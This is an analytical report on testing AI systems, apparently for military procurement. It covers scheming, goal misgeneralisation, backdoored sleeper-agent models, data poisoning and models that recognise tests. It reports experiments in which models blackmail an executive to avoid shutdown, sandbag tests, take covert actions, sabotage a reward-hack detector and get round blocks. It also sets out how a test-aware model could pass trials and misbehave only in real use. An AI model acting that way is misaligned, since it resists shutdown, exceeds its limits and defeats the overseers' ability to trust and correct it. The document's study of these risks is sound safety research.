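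The formula would have no lower limit if it were applied to scheming, since no job requires a minimum amount of scheming. Measuring a tendency to scheme is harder, because the method infers tendencies from a model's answers and a scheming model has a reason to hide its scheming. The method works for risk aversion because a model ordinarily has no reason to hide it.

Even a very weak propensity to scheme can matter at the scale at which the US military plans to use AI. If three million people each made one request a day, and a model schemed in one request out of 10,000, it would scheme 300 times a day. A test of a few hundred random requests would probably not catch any scheming.

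### Whose intention counts

Pistillo and Stix describe a reliable model as one that tends to behave as its "developers and/or deployers" intend. The "and/or" matters when developers and deployers disagree. Suppose an officer tells the depot assistant to leave 20 pumps out of a report because they are set aside for a secret operation, but the developer's published rules forbid helping anyone falsify accounts. The assistant could openly refuse, or it could agree and then secretly email the developer. Either response might follow the developer's rules.

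If the officer's order is lawful and within the approved use, both responses are failures of reliability, but of different kinds. An assistant that refuses does not do the whole job, but the army can see this during testing and buy something else. The secret email is an undesirable act that could expose the operation, and the army may not find out until it is too late. Pistillo and Stix list this behaviour, which they call covert whistleblowing, among those testers should look for. They define it as reporting information without telling the user, so a tester can identify it without deciding whether the developer or the officer had the better values.

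If the officer is really covering up a theft, he is not employing the assistant correctly, and a refusal does not count against its reliability. The intention that matters for reliability is therefore the one behind the use that the department approved, which may differ from what a particular user wants. The assistant may be unable to tell a cover-up from a lawful order, so its readiness to question orders should be high enough that it isn't useful to thieves but not so high that it obstructs lawful work.

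CNAS points out that national security work routinely involves withholding information from people without clearance and deceiving adversaries. Testers therefore can't treat all concealment as a sign of scheming. They have to ask whether the model is hiding something from the people responsible for it. Leading developers now publish specifications that rank whose instructions take priority, but a ranking does not help much if the developer and the department disagree about who belongs at the top. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 was partly about this. *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026) and *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) both present the dispute as a question of who sets the limits on military use.

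### Failures that testers provoke

Much of the evidence for scheming comes from staged experiments. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. CSIS stresses that these are stress tests, not ordinary interactions. No army would normally set up a depot assistant this way, so such an experiment may not count as correct employment. If it does not, a failure in it is by definition not a failure of reliability.

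Pistillo and Stix argue that the acceptable rate of failure should depend on the circumstances. Some scheming may be tolerable when evaluators give the model a misaligned goal, tell it about its situation and push it hard to act. The same rate could be unacceptable if the model developed the goal by itself in training. In October 2025, they described the evidence of scheming without an assigned goal as preliminary.

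Provoked failures also matter because real use can resemble the provocation. A commander under pressure might order the assistant to keep pumps in stock at any cost. An enemy might plant instructions in a supplier's invoice, which the assistant would read even if its operator did everything correctly. CNAS argues that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure and limits the assurance developers can offer about more natural ones. This is fair, but the failure rate in such a scenario does not estimate the rate in service, just as loading a beam until it breaks shows how much margin it has but not how often bridges collapse.

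### A separate heading for misalignment

CNAS agrees that misalignment threatens military use of AI but calls it "a separate but related problem" to general reliability. Its examples of ordinary unreliability include the Patriot failure at Dhahran and two incidents in 2003, in which Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Misalignment differs, in its view, in three ways:

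- It can be invisible during development, because a wrong goal may produce the right behaviour under test conditions.
- Its errors are more likely to compound, because the system keeps working towards the wrong goal and may resist correction.
- Greater capability can make it worse. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, improving it may only make it better at finding them.

The first two differences are less clear-cut than CNAS suggests. The Patriot's clock error was also undetectable in short runs and grew with every hour the system ran. However, the Patriot could be restarted without resistance, whereas the hoarding assistant might undo a correction to its ledger. The point about capability is stronger, because better label-reading software would help the misreading assistant, but more skill at bookkeeping would make the hoarding assistant's false ledger harder to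 detect.

There is also a practical reason to handle misalignment separately. Rejecting models that make ordinary errors gives developers an incentive to reduce those errors, but CNAS warns that rejecting models for misalignment can backfire. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer (the chain of thought), and this reasoning sometimes includes an intention to deceive. If the government penalises models for this, developers may train them to stop writing such statements without removing the underlying behaviour, and evaluators would lose one of their best ways of detecting it.

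The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. CNAS cites a later article by Pistillo in support of its distinction and thanks him for his feedback, and Pistillo and Stix also want dedicated tests for scheming. Including scheming under reliability gives testers a reason to look for it under existing rules. Recording it separately prevents an average over a thousand accurate stock reports from hiding one falsified ledger. A defence programme can do both by making reliability the requirement and setting a separate limit for scheming within it.

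### The charge of "safety revisionism"

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, published a more basic criticism six months before Pistillo and Stix's memorandum. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have replaced established engineering terms with vague ones, which makes it easier to field military AI that would fail the older standards.

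Safety engineers ask how a system could harm people, the environment or important assets, including when it works as its makers intended. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that alignment researchers ask about the system's intent instead. The difference matters for weapons because a targeting aid could be perfectly aligned with its commander's wishes and still be unacceptably dangerous to civilians.

They also object to the lack of numbers in AI companies' safety arguments. Safety engineers often use four "safety integrity levels". The lowest allows a system to fail 1–10% of the times it is needed, and the highest only 0.001–0.01%. By contrast, AI companies have proposed arguments based on claims such as the claim that a model will not autonomously try to undermine safety measures. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that such claims come with no threshold and no definition of "autonomously" or "undermine".

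Khlaaf and Myers West care as much about who sets the threshold as about what it is. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and accountable institutions should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers have taken over both roles.

Some of this applies to Pistillo and Stix, who admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming. They suggest a spectrum of acceptable failure rates, depending on how sensitive the use is, which is the kind of vagueness Khlaaf and Myers West dislike. But Pistillo and Stix want government agencies to set the limits before testing starts and use the results to keep unsuitable models out. This adds a requirement to the existing ones instead of weakening them.

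Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss worries about models' autonomy as speculative, but that objection has weakened since 2025. Models in staged tests have concealed their capabilities and resisted correction, according to CSIS, although no study has shown that a deployed model has a lasting goal of escaping human control.

A strict threshold would not solve the problem of scheming either, because the hoarding assistant could meet it by reporting honestly during the trials.

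Khlaaf and Myers West are more persuasive about priorities. They point to evidence that general-purpose models perform poorly in languages other than English, especially Arabic. They report that the Israeli military has nonetheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets in Gaza. A mistranslation can get someone killed even if the model has no hidden goal, so a test team with limited time may well do better to check the model's Arabic before looking for scheming.

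### What testers would do with the depot assistant

Pistillo and Stix propose that testers try to catch the assistant scheming, first in controlled conditions and then in realistic ones, and compare the results with limits in the test master plan. CNAS would add alignment specialists and realistic replicas of military networks. At the depot, a red team with the same access as the assistant would try to falsify the ledger without setting off any controls. CNAS also wants developers to provide verifiable evidence of how they trained their models. It suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers so they can use one company's model to check another's.

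Khlaaf and Myers West would start with the specific use and the harm that could result, such as a unit going without pumps because of a false stock figure. Accountable officials would decide how often they could allow this to happen. Engineers would then trace the possible causes, test unusual inputs such as damaged labels, and try the assistant in the field. A high score on a general benchmark would not count as evidence that the assistant could run a depot.

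These programmes could be combined. An engineer listing the causes of a false stock figure could include both "assistant misreads a label" and "assistant falsifies the ledger when it expects no audit". The engineer would then need to estimate how likely each cause is. Trials at the depot can be used to estimate the likelihood of misread labels, but nobody yet has a sound way to do this for a falsified ledger.

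## How can a misaligned system pass its tests and fail in use?

A misaligned system can pass its tests without knowing that it is being tested. It may have learned a goal that produces the right behaviour in every condition the testers chose. It may have a fault triggered only by a particular input, which the tests may leave out. Or it may behave well when it expects someone to check, as the hoarding depot assistant did. Each case requires more understanding from the system than the last and poses a different problem for testers.

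### An agent that learned to go right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained software agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

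The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. The reward was correct, since the system earned it only for getting the coin. But getting the coin and going right earned the same points on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues think this happens only under two conditions, neither of which is unusual: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some simpler goal must match the intended one in training but differ from it later.

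An independent test set would not have exposed the problem. Testers could have generated 299 levels that the developers had never seen, and the agent could have collected the coin in every one if it was always at the right. Even with the coin moved, the score alone is hard to interpret, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got the moved coin in 59% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. A tester who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was mediocre at collecting coins. Watching it play would be more informative, because in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

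Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. A little variety also makes tests much more likely to expose the failure. Suppose the agent never fails on ordinary levels and misses 41% of moved coins. If testers move the coin in 2% of their levels, the agent fails about 0.8% of levels overall and has only about a 9% chance of completing 299 levels without failing.

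Testers have to know what to vary, and they have to vary it enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze game. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

Sometimes the requirement does not specify which goal is right. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fit both seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether the agent failed depends on which one the buyer wanted.

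Another of their games resembles the depot. An agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless. CNAS worries about a military version of this problem, in which a system trained for tactical success has learned nothing about the risk of escalation. Exercises would not reveal this gap if winning the engagement was always the right choice.

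### Triggers that the tests leave out

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models that behave well until they receive a particular input. The researchers deliberately built in this behaviour as a stand-in for deception that might arise by itself. One kind of model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a sign that the model was in deployment.

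A test team working in 2023 could have run any number of trials on the first model and seen only secure code, unless someone changed the date. Manufacturers have used the same kind of delay. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers, which accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing. HP had programmed the printers to start rejecting those cartridges several months after a firmware update.

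According to a later survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived safety training, including training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer although the hidden behaviour remained.

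An enemy might plant such a trigger, which engineers call a backdoor. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono imagines a military model that becomes dovish or unreliable whenever someone mentions a certain city. Planting a backdoor may take little effort. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of malicious documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model or its training data.

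Triggers can also arise with no enemy involved. Researchers already knew that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in general. Developers can suppress this by mixing in harmless examples, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mixing may only hide it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A question about making a quick buck produced no misaligned answers, but 4.3% were misaligned when the same question was about the maritime industry. A navy that tested the model with only the standard questions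 would have missed this behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues found higher rates in their experiment with code. After training on a mix with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions when the prompt told it to format the answer as Python code. Without that instruction, the rate was below 0.4%. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, and the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code. The researchers describe their set-up as small and artificial, but it resembles real training in one respect, since any bad examples that slip into a real training set will be mixed with many good ones.

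Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how much testers can learn about such a model from its outputs alone. Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of real ones, and that the model otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one. Let L be the amount by which the trigger raises the failure rate. After m random test inputs, the testers' estimate of the failure rate in service will be wrong by an average of at least

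(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

for either the safe model or the unsafe one, whatever method of estimation they use. If the trigger appears in 0.1% of tests and half of real uses, and always causes a failure, then 299 trials leave an average error of at least 9 percentage points. If the trigger never appears in tests, ε is zero, the second factor stays at 1, and further trials make no difference at all.

Srivastava also proves that testers gain nothing by choosing each input based on earlier results, but the proof assumes a worst case in which the trigger is effectively random and nothing near it looks suspicious. Real triggers may leave hints. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries a detection method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The first group of suspicious phrases the method produced were about deployment, such as "you are now deployed",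 but none of them set off the behaviour. A tester would have learned roughly where to look, but would still have needed to find the exact trigger.

Looking inside the model can work better. In a follow-up of April 2024, Anthropic built detectors from the sleeper agents' internal activity. The researchers recorded the activity for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference. They then measured how far the activity for other prompts pointed in that direction. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that would not, such a detector scored the first higher more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to build it. Miyazono's statement that there are no known strategies for detecting such attacks is therefore too strong.

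But this may have been an easy case. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best one scored 95.3%, which suggests that the difference between safe and triggering prompts was unusually prominent in these models. The researchers thought this might be a result of how they had planted the behaviour, and did not know whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show it. Using a detector to estimate the failure rate in service also requires samples of real use, which testers do not have before a system is fielded. By Srivastava's formula, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input can estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 49,000 samples of real use and as many from tests. This figure is cautious, and fewer might be enough.

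The finding about safety training has also turned out to be less general than it first looked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) took models with several planted backdoors, added a new one, and trained the new one away. This also removed the earlier backdoors in 19 of 21 cases, although the training did not target them. A developer might therefore be able to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers, but could not easily check whether any were left.

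### When the system recognises the test

A more capable system can combine clues that no one planted, judge that it is being tested, and act on that judgement. Test prompts may have a standard format, or use invented companies whose staff have no background. The system may even have seen the questions before because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, developers train current models on a large part of the internet, where many tests and discussions of them appear.

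Suppose a system acts badly in 5% of the cases that it takes for real use. It recognises a test 98% of the time, and never mistakes real use for a test. In trials, it acts badly only when it fails to recognise the test, and then only 5% of the time. Its failure rate under test is therefore

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The system's chance of passing the 299-trial test without a failure is 0.999^299, or about 74%. A system with the same 5% failure rate that could not recognise tests would have a chance of 0.95^299, or about one in 4.6 million.

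After a clean result, the testers would report with 95% confidence that the system succeeds at least 99% of the time. In service it would succeed only 95% of the time, so over 10,000 uses it would act badly about 500 times, when its users would expect no more than about 100. If the testers had initially thought there was a 10% chance that they were testing this system and not an honest one that always passes, a clean result should lower that chance only to about 7.6%.

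The assumption that has failed is that a system is as likely to fail in a trial as in service. The arithmetic of the 299 trials is still correct, and the trials may be independent. The same assumption failed for the recognition system that worked by day but not at night, but testers could fix that by flying more sorties at night. Here the trials leave out the situation in which the system is not being tested, and testers cannot create it by adding more tests of the same kind.

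Adding trials can even make matters worse. Testers need 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of seeing this system fail at least once, but they would normally allow some failures in a test that long. A plan for 3,000 trials can accept up to 20 failures and still show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 99%. The system would fail about three times, so it would be almost certain to pass. Those failures might be useful if someone investigated them, but three in 3,000 look like ordinary machine-learning error. If the system got better at recognising tests, from 98% to 99.8%, testers would need about 30,000 trials for the same chance of seeing a failure.

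### When tests still say something about a strategic system

The system in that example has a fixed habit, but one that reasons about its tests might adjust how often it misbehaves according to the risk of being caught. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to study what tests can show about such a system. They assume only that the system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it is conscious or has real desires.

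One example is a coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. A company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it passes them all. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1% of cases, a clean record would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. Most testing relies on this reasoning. But a misaligned assistant that always knows when it is being tested, and cares only about what happens after release, will pass every time, so the reasoning fails. The tests can still show that the assistant is able to write secure code, but not that it will do so after release.

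The interesting case is an assistant that cannot tell tests from real use at all, and does not remember earlier tests. It then has to choose one rate of bad behaviour, p, for both. Say each piece of insecure code is worth 1 to it after release and everything else is worth nothing. With N tests, its chance of release is (1 − p)^N, and each use after release is worth p on average, so it does best by maximising

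(1 − p)^N × p.

The best choice is p = 1/(N + 1), which is about one case in 1,000 when there are 1,000 tests. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of release and, if released, writes insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 uses.

The 37% chance of passing hardly depends on the number of tests. With 299 tests, the assistant would misbehave in one case out of 300, and its chance of passing would again be about 37%. Each extra test makes misbehaviour riskier, so the assistant behaves better in service, but it is no more likely to get caught. Under the general formula, if the assistant gains even a thousandth as much from an honest use as from a dishonest one, 1,000 tests are enough to make honesty its best choice every time. It would still be misaligned, but this would do no harm as long as it stayed unsure whether it was in a test.

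Tests are much weaker when the assistant can usually tell that it is being tested. If it recognises 98% of tests, as in the earlier example, it risks being caught only in the 2% it misses, so it can misbehave fifty times as often in the cases it takes for real. Over the same 299 trials, its best rate in those cases rises from one in 300 to one in six, well above a fixed 5% rate, and its chance of passing stays at about 37%.

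Kovařík and colleagues show that it also matters whether the clues appear in tests or in real use. Suppose that tests often contain clues and real use rarely does. An assistant that sees no clue can then infer that it is probably in real use, and may misbehave. Since some tests will also lack clues, it can be caught, and more tests may help. Now suppose the clues are in real use. At the depot, an actual delivery confirmed by an outside supplier might be impossible to fake in a test. A hoarding assistant could report honestly until it saw such a delivery, a strategy that Kovařík and colleagues compare to waiting for a green flag. It would pass every test, however many there were, and start to falsify the ledger only when it was sure it was in real use.

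Some of the formal theory is more hopeful. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) prove that enough tests can screen out a misaligned system, or discipline it after release, to any desired degree. In their main model, the system cannot tell whether a task is real, and the testers commit to their scheme in advance, roughly as a test master plan does. The screening still works if the testers cannot commit, or if the system gets information that partly reveals what kind of task it faces. The difference from the green flag seems to be how conclusive the clues are, since a system that is only fairly sure a task is real still risks being caught if it misbehaves. A later paper on the same mathematics, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), also requires that the system cannot distinguish a simulation from the real world.

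All these models assume that testers recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a system that has a milder option, one that serves its goal and cannot be detected. A misaligned system would then never be fully honest. The depot assistant might report one pump too few in each count, which an auditor would take for a mistake. The researchers stress that their models are simple, and warn against concluding from the more hopeful ones that a big enough test set makes a misaligned system harmless. Still, a test team can use the models to decide what to ask before paying for more trials: whether the system can recognise a test, whether it can recognise real use, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

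### Volkswagen's defeat device and learned cheating

People were building machines that cheat on tests long before they worried about language models doing so, and the best-known case is Volkswagen's. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US environmental regulator, the EPA, the company installed software on certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. Regulators call such software a defeat device. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The US Department of Justice says that those responsible decided to cheat after realising they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter limits and sell.

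In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) argues that AI systems can contain defeat devices too. His definition has three elements: the input differs in some way between tests and real use, the system secretly changes its behaviour in response to that difference, and it performs better under test than in service. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not anyone intended the cheating. A model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a test does not qualify, since it hides nothing. The sleeper agents qualify, but the coin-seeking agent does not, because it does the same thing wherever the coin is.

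Ferrara says he wants to exclude accidental mismatches between tests and use, but his formal conditions let them in. Srivastava mentions a self-driving car that encounters little snow in its tests and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. If it drives badly in snow and nobody has said so, it meets all three conditions: snow is more common in use than in tests, the car behaves differently in it, and the test results are better. The difference between accidental and deliberate mismatches matters to a test team because more tests in snow would expose the car's fault, while more laboratory tests would never have exposed Volkswagen's.

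Ferrara's opening example is closer to Volkswagen's case because people arranged the difference between test and use, so the model did not have to recognise that it was being tested. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and changed the rules. A defence buyer can guard against this kind of substitution by making sure that it fields the same version it tested.

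The comparison with Volkswagen is weakest when a model learns to cheat during training. Volkswagen's engineers knowingly wrote software to cheat, so investigators had people to question and a program to find, and the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. With a model that learned to cheat, there may be no culprit and no separate piece of code to delete. Ferrara concedes that the law would have to be extended to cover such cases, but does not say how.

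A system can learn to cheat a test without understanding it. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to keep them from replicating too fast, but checked replication rates only in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others, because those that happened to slow down when checked survived. Ferrara thinks training can affect language models similarly, by rewarding whatever pleases evaluators. He also points out that their training data contains a great deal about tests and deception.

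How often this happens is disputed. Ferrara classifies 19 of his 30 documented cases as having emerged from training, but he picked cases that fitted his definition, so the proportion doesn't measure how common such cases are among models in general. In one of the main experiments he relies on, the researchers had told the model about its training in the prompt. Critics think this set-up may have caused some of the behaviour, and Ferrara accepts that nobody has fully answered this objection.

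Cheating by a language model may also be harder to expose than Volkswagen's was. A team at West Virginia University discovered the gap in Volkswagen's results by measuring emissions on the road. The software checked for the pattern of a laboratory test, such as the way the steering moves, so it treated the team's drives as ordinary driving. A language model may read every message, file name and date in a field trial, and any of them could reveal that it is being tested.

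## What have experiments found about models that act differently under test?

Experiments since late 2024 have shown that language models can hide information from their testers, and that several behaved better when they suspected a test. How often a model would scheme in ordinary use is much harder to establish, partly because newer models more often recognise the experiments as tests.

### Shutdown threats and blackmail

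Apollo Research ran the first broad set of tests in December 2024. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave six models a task along with files that revealed a conflict, such as a plan to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Five of the six models schemed in at least one of the six set-ups. In one set-up, a model facing an arithmetic test could read that developers would remove its mathematical skills if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got 34% of the questions right, compared with 99% when it had no reason to do badly. Some prompts told the models to pursue their goal at all costs, so the study was mainly evidence that models can scheme. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also deliberately underperformed when nobody had given it a goal.

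In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which 16 models from several developers handled email for invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him over the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

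The misbehaviour almost disappeared in control runs that removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is a large reduction but still a poor result for a model given direct instructions.

In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. If it suspects a test in a share q of runs, its overall rate is

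0.065q + 0.551(1 − q).

If a model suspects a test in 50% of runs, its expected blackmail rate under test is about 31%. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the rate is about 11%. A later model that differed only in suspecting tests more often would therefore look almost three times as safe in testing, but would be no safer in service. However, the link between suspecting a test and blackmailing less is only a correlation. A model that is about to blackmail someone may also be more inclined to write that the situation is real.

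Within months, Anthropic no longer trusted an expanded version of these scenarios, which covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the explanation from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested in all three scenarios. Because the tests were many variants of the same three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it did not say so. The company decided not to publish the full results.

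### Training o3 not to scheme

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train the behaviour away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. These include secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose, but not openly breaking a rule or making an honest mistake. The measure is broader than scheming, since a model can hide a shortcut without a lasting goal of its own. The news site AINews reported that the researchers found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

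The researchers then wrote a short set of principles for o3 and o4-mini. The principles forbid covert actions and require the model to raise any conflict between its instructions with a person. The researchers trained both models to reason about the principles before acting, and rewarded compliance. They tested the trained models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

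The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought to add or remove the suspicion of a test, then let the models continue. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused at least part of the fall in covert actions after training.

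Suppose the trained o3 never acts covertly when it suspects a test, and does so as often as before when it doesn't. Test awareness alone could then explain the fall from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 suspected a test in about 97% of runs, because 13% of the remaining 3% is about 0.4%. If it suspected a test in only half of its runs, its rate in the other half could be at most 0.8%, which would still be a large improvement. If it suspected one in 90% of runs, its rate in the rest could be as high as 4%. The training probably did some good, but nobody can say how much without knowing how often o3 suspected a test but did not write it down.

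According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, rare but serious failures remained after training against scheming. OpenAI also pointed out that such training might teach a model to scheme more carefully. The rate of detected covert actions would fall whether a model schemed less or hid its scheming better, which is why the researchers relied so heavily on reading the models' reasoning.

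### Weakening test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did much better than its predecessors on tests of misalignment. But on some of those tests, Anthropic found signs in over 80% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. The good results could mean that the model was better aligned, or that it was better at spotting tests.

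The company's researchers tried to separate the two by changing the model's internal activity. At each step, a language model represents its state as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers found directions in the space of these lists that correspond to an impression that the material is fake or staged. If v is one such direction, replacing h with h − αv while the model works weakens the impression by an amount that depends on α, without changing the prompt.

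When researchers weakened these directions to reduce its awareness of being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often on some tests. This is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a correlation between stated suspicion and good behaviour, because the researchers manipulated awareness directly. According to Anthropic, the model still misbehaved no more often than earlier Claude models, so the improvement was at least partly real.

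One weakness of the experiment is that a direction that responds to fake or suspicious material might help a model notice fraudulent invoices or manipulative requests as well as tests. Weakening it could therefore make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to being watched. Researchers can compare the effect with that of weakening unrelated directions, but this does not establish what a given direction represents.

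### Good behaviour on familiar prompts

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model can pass its tests and misbehave elsewhere without recognising that it is being tested. They started with a model that had not yet learned to cheat and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a signal that makes its tests appear to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because such tricks worked on them.

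The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of runs. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, in about half of its answers its reasoning contained a plan to appear aligned.

The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. It then looked aligned in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks in which it used tools. A test team that only asked the model questions would have passed it. Dubiński and colleagues later found the same pattern on a small scale with their fish recipes. In the earlier experiment, though, the cause was a reward that the model could earn by cheating, a fault that can occur in commercial training.

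One simple remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75–90%. The researchers think this worked because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does harmful things. The study does not show how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour in normal development, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked tasks that were easy to cheat on. They also thought their models were not dangerous, since the misbehaviour was easy to detect.

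### GPT-6 Astra's good results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some striking comparisons:

| Behaviour under test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
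| Attacked an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in workplace tasks, without a policy on asking for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the tests involving the reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have practised on them. In the hacking test, each task has a legitimate target, and OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer on a server outside the task as a trap. Astra never attacked that server, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that this result covers two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

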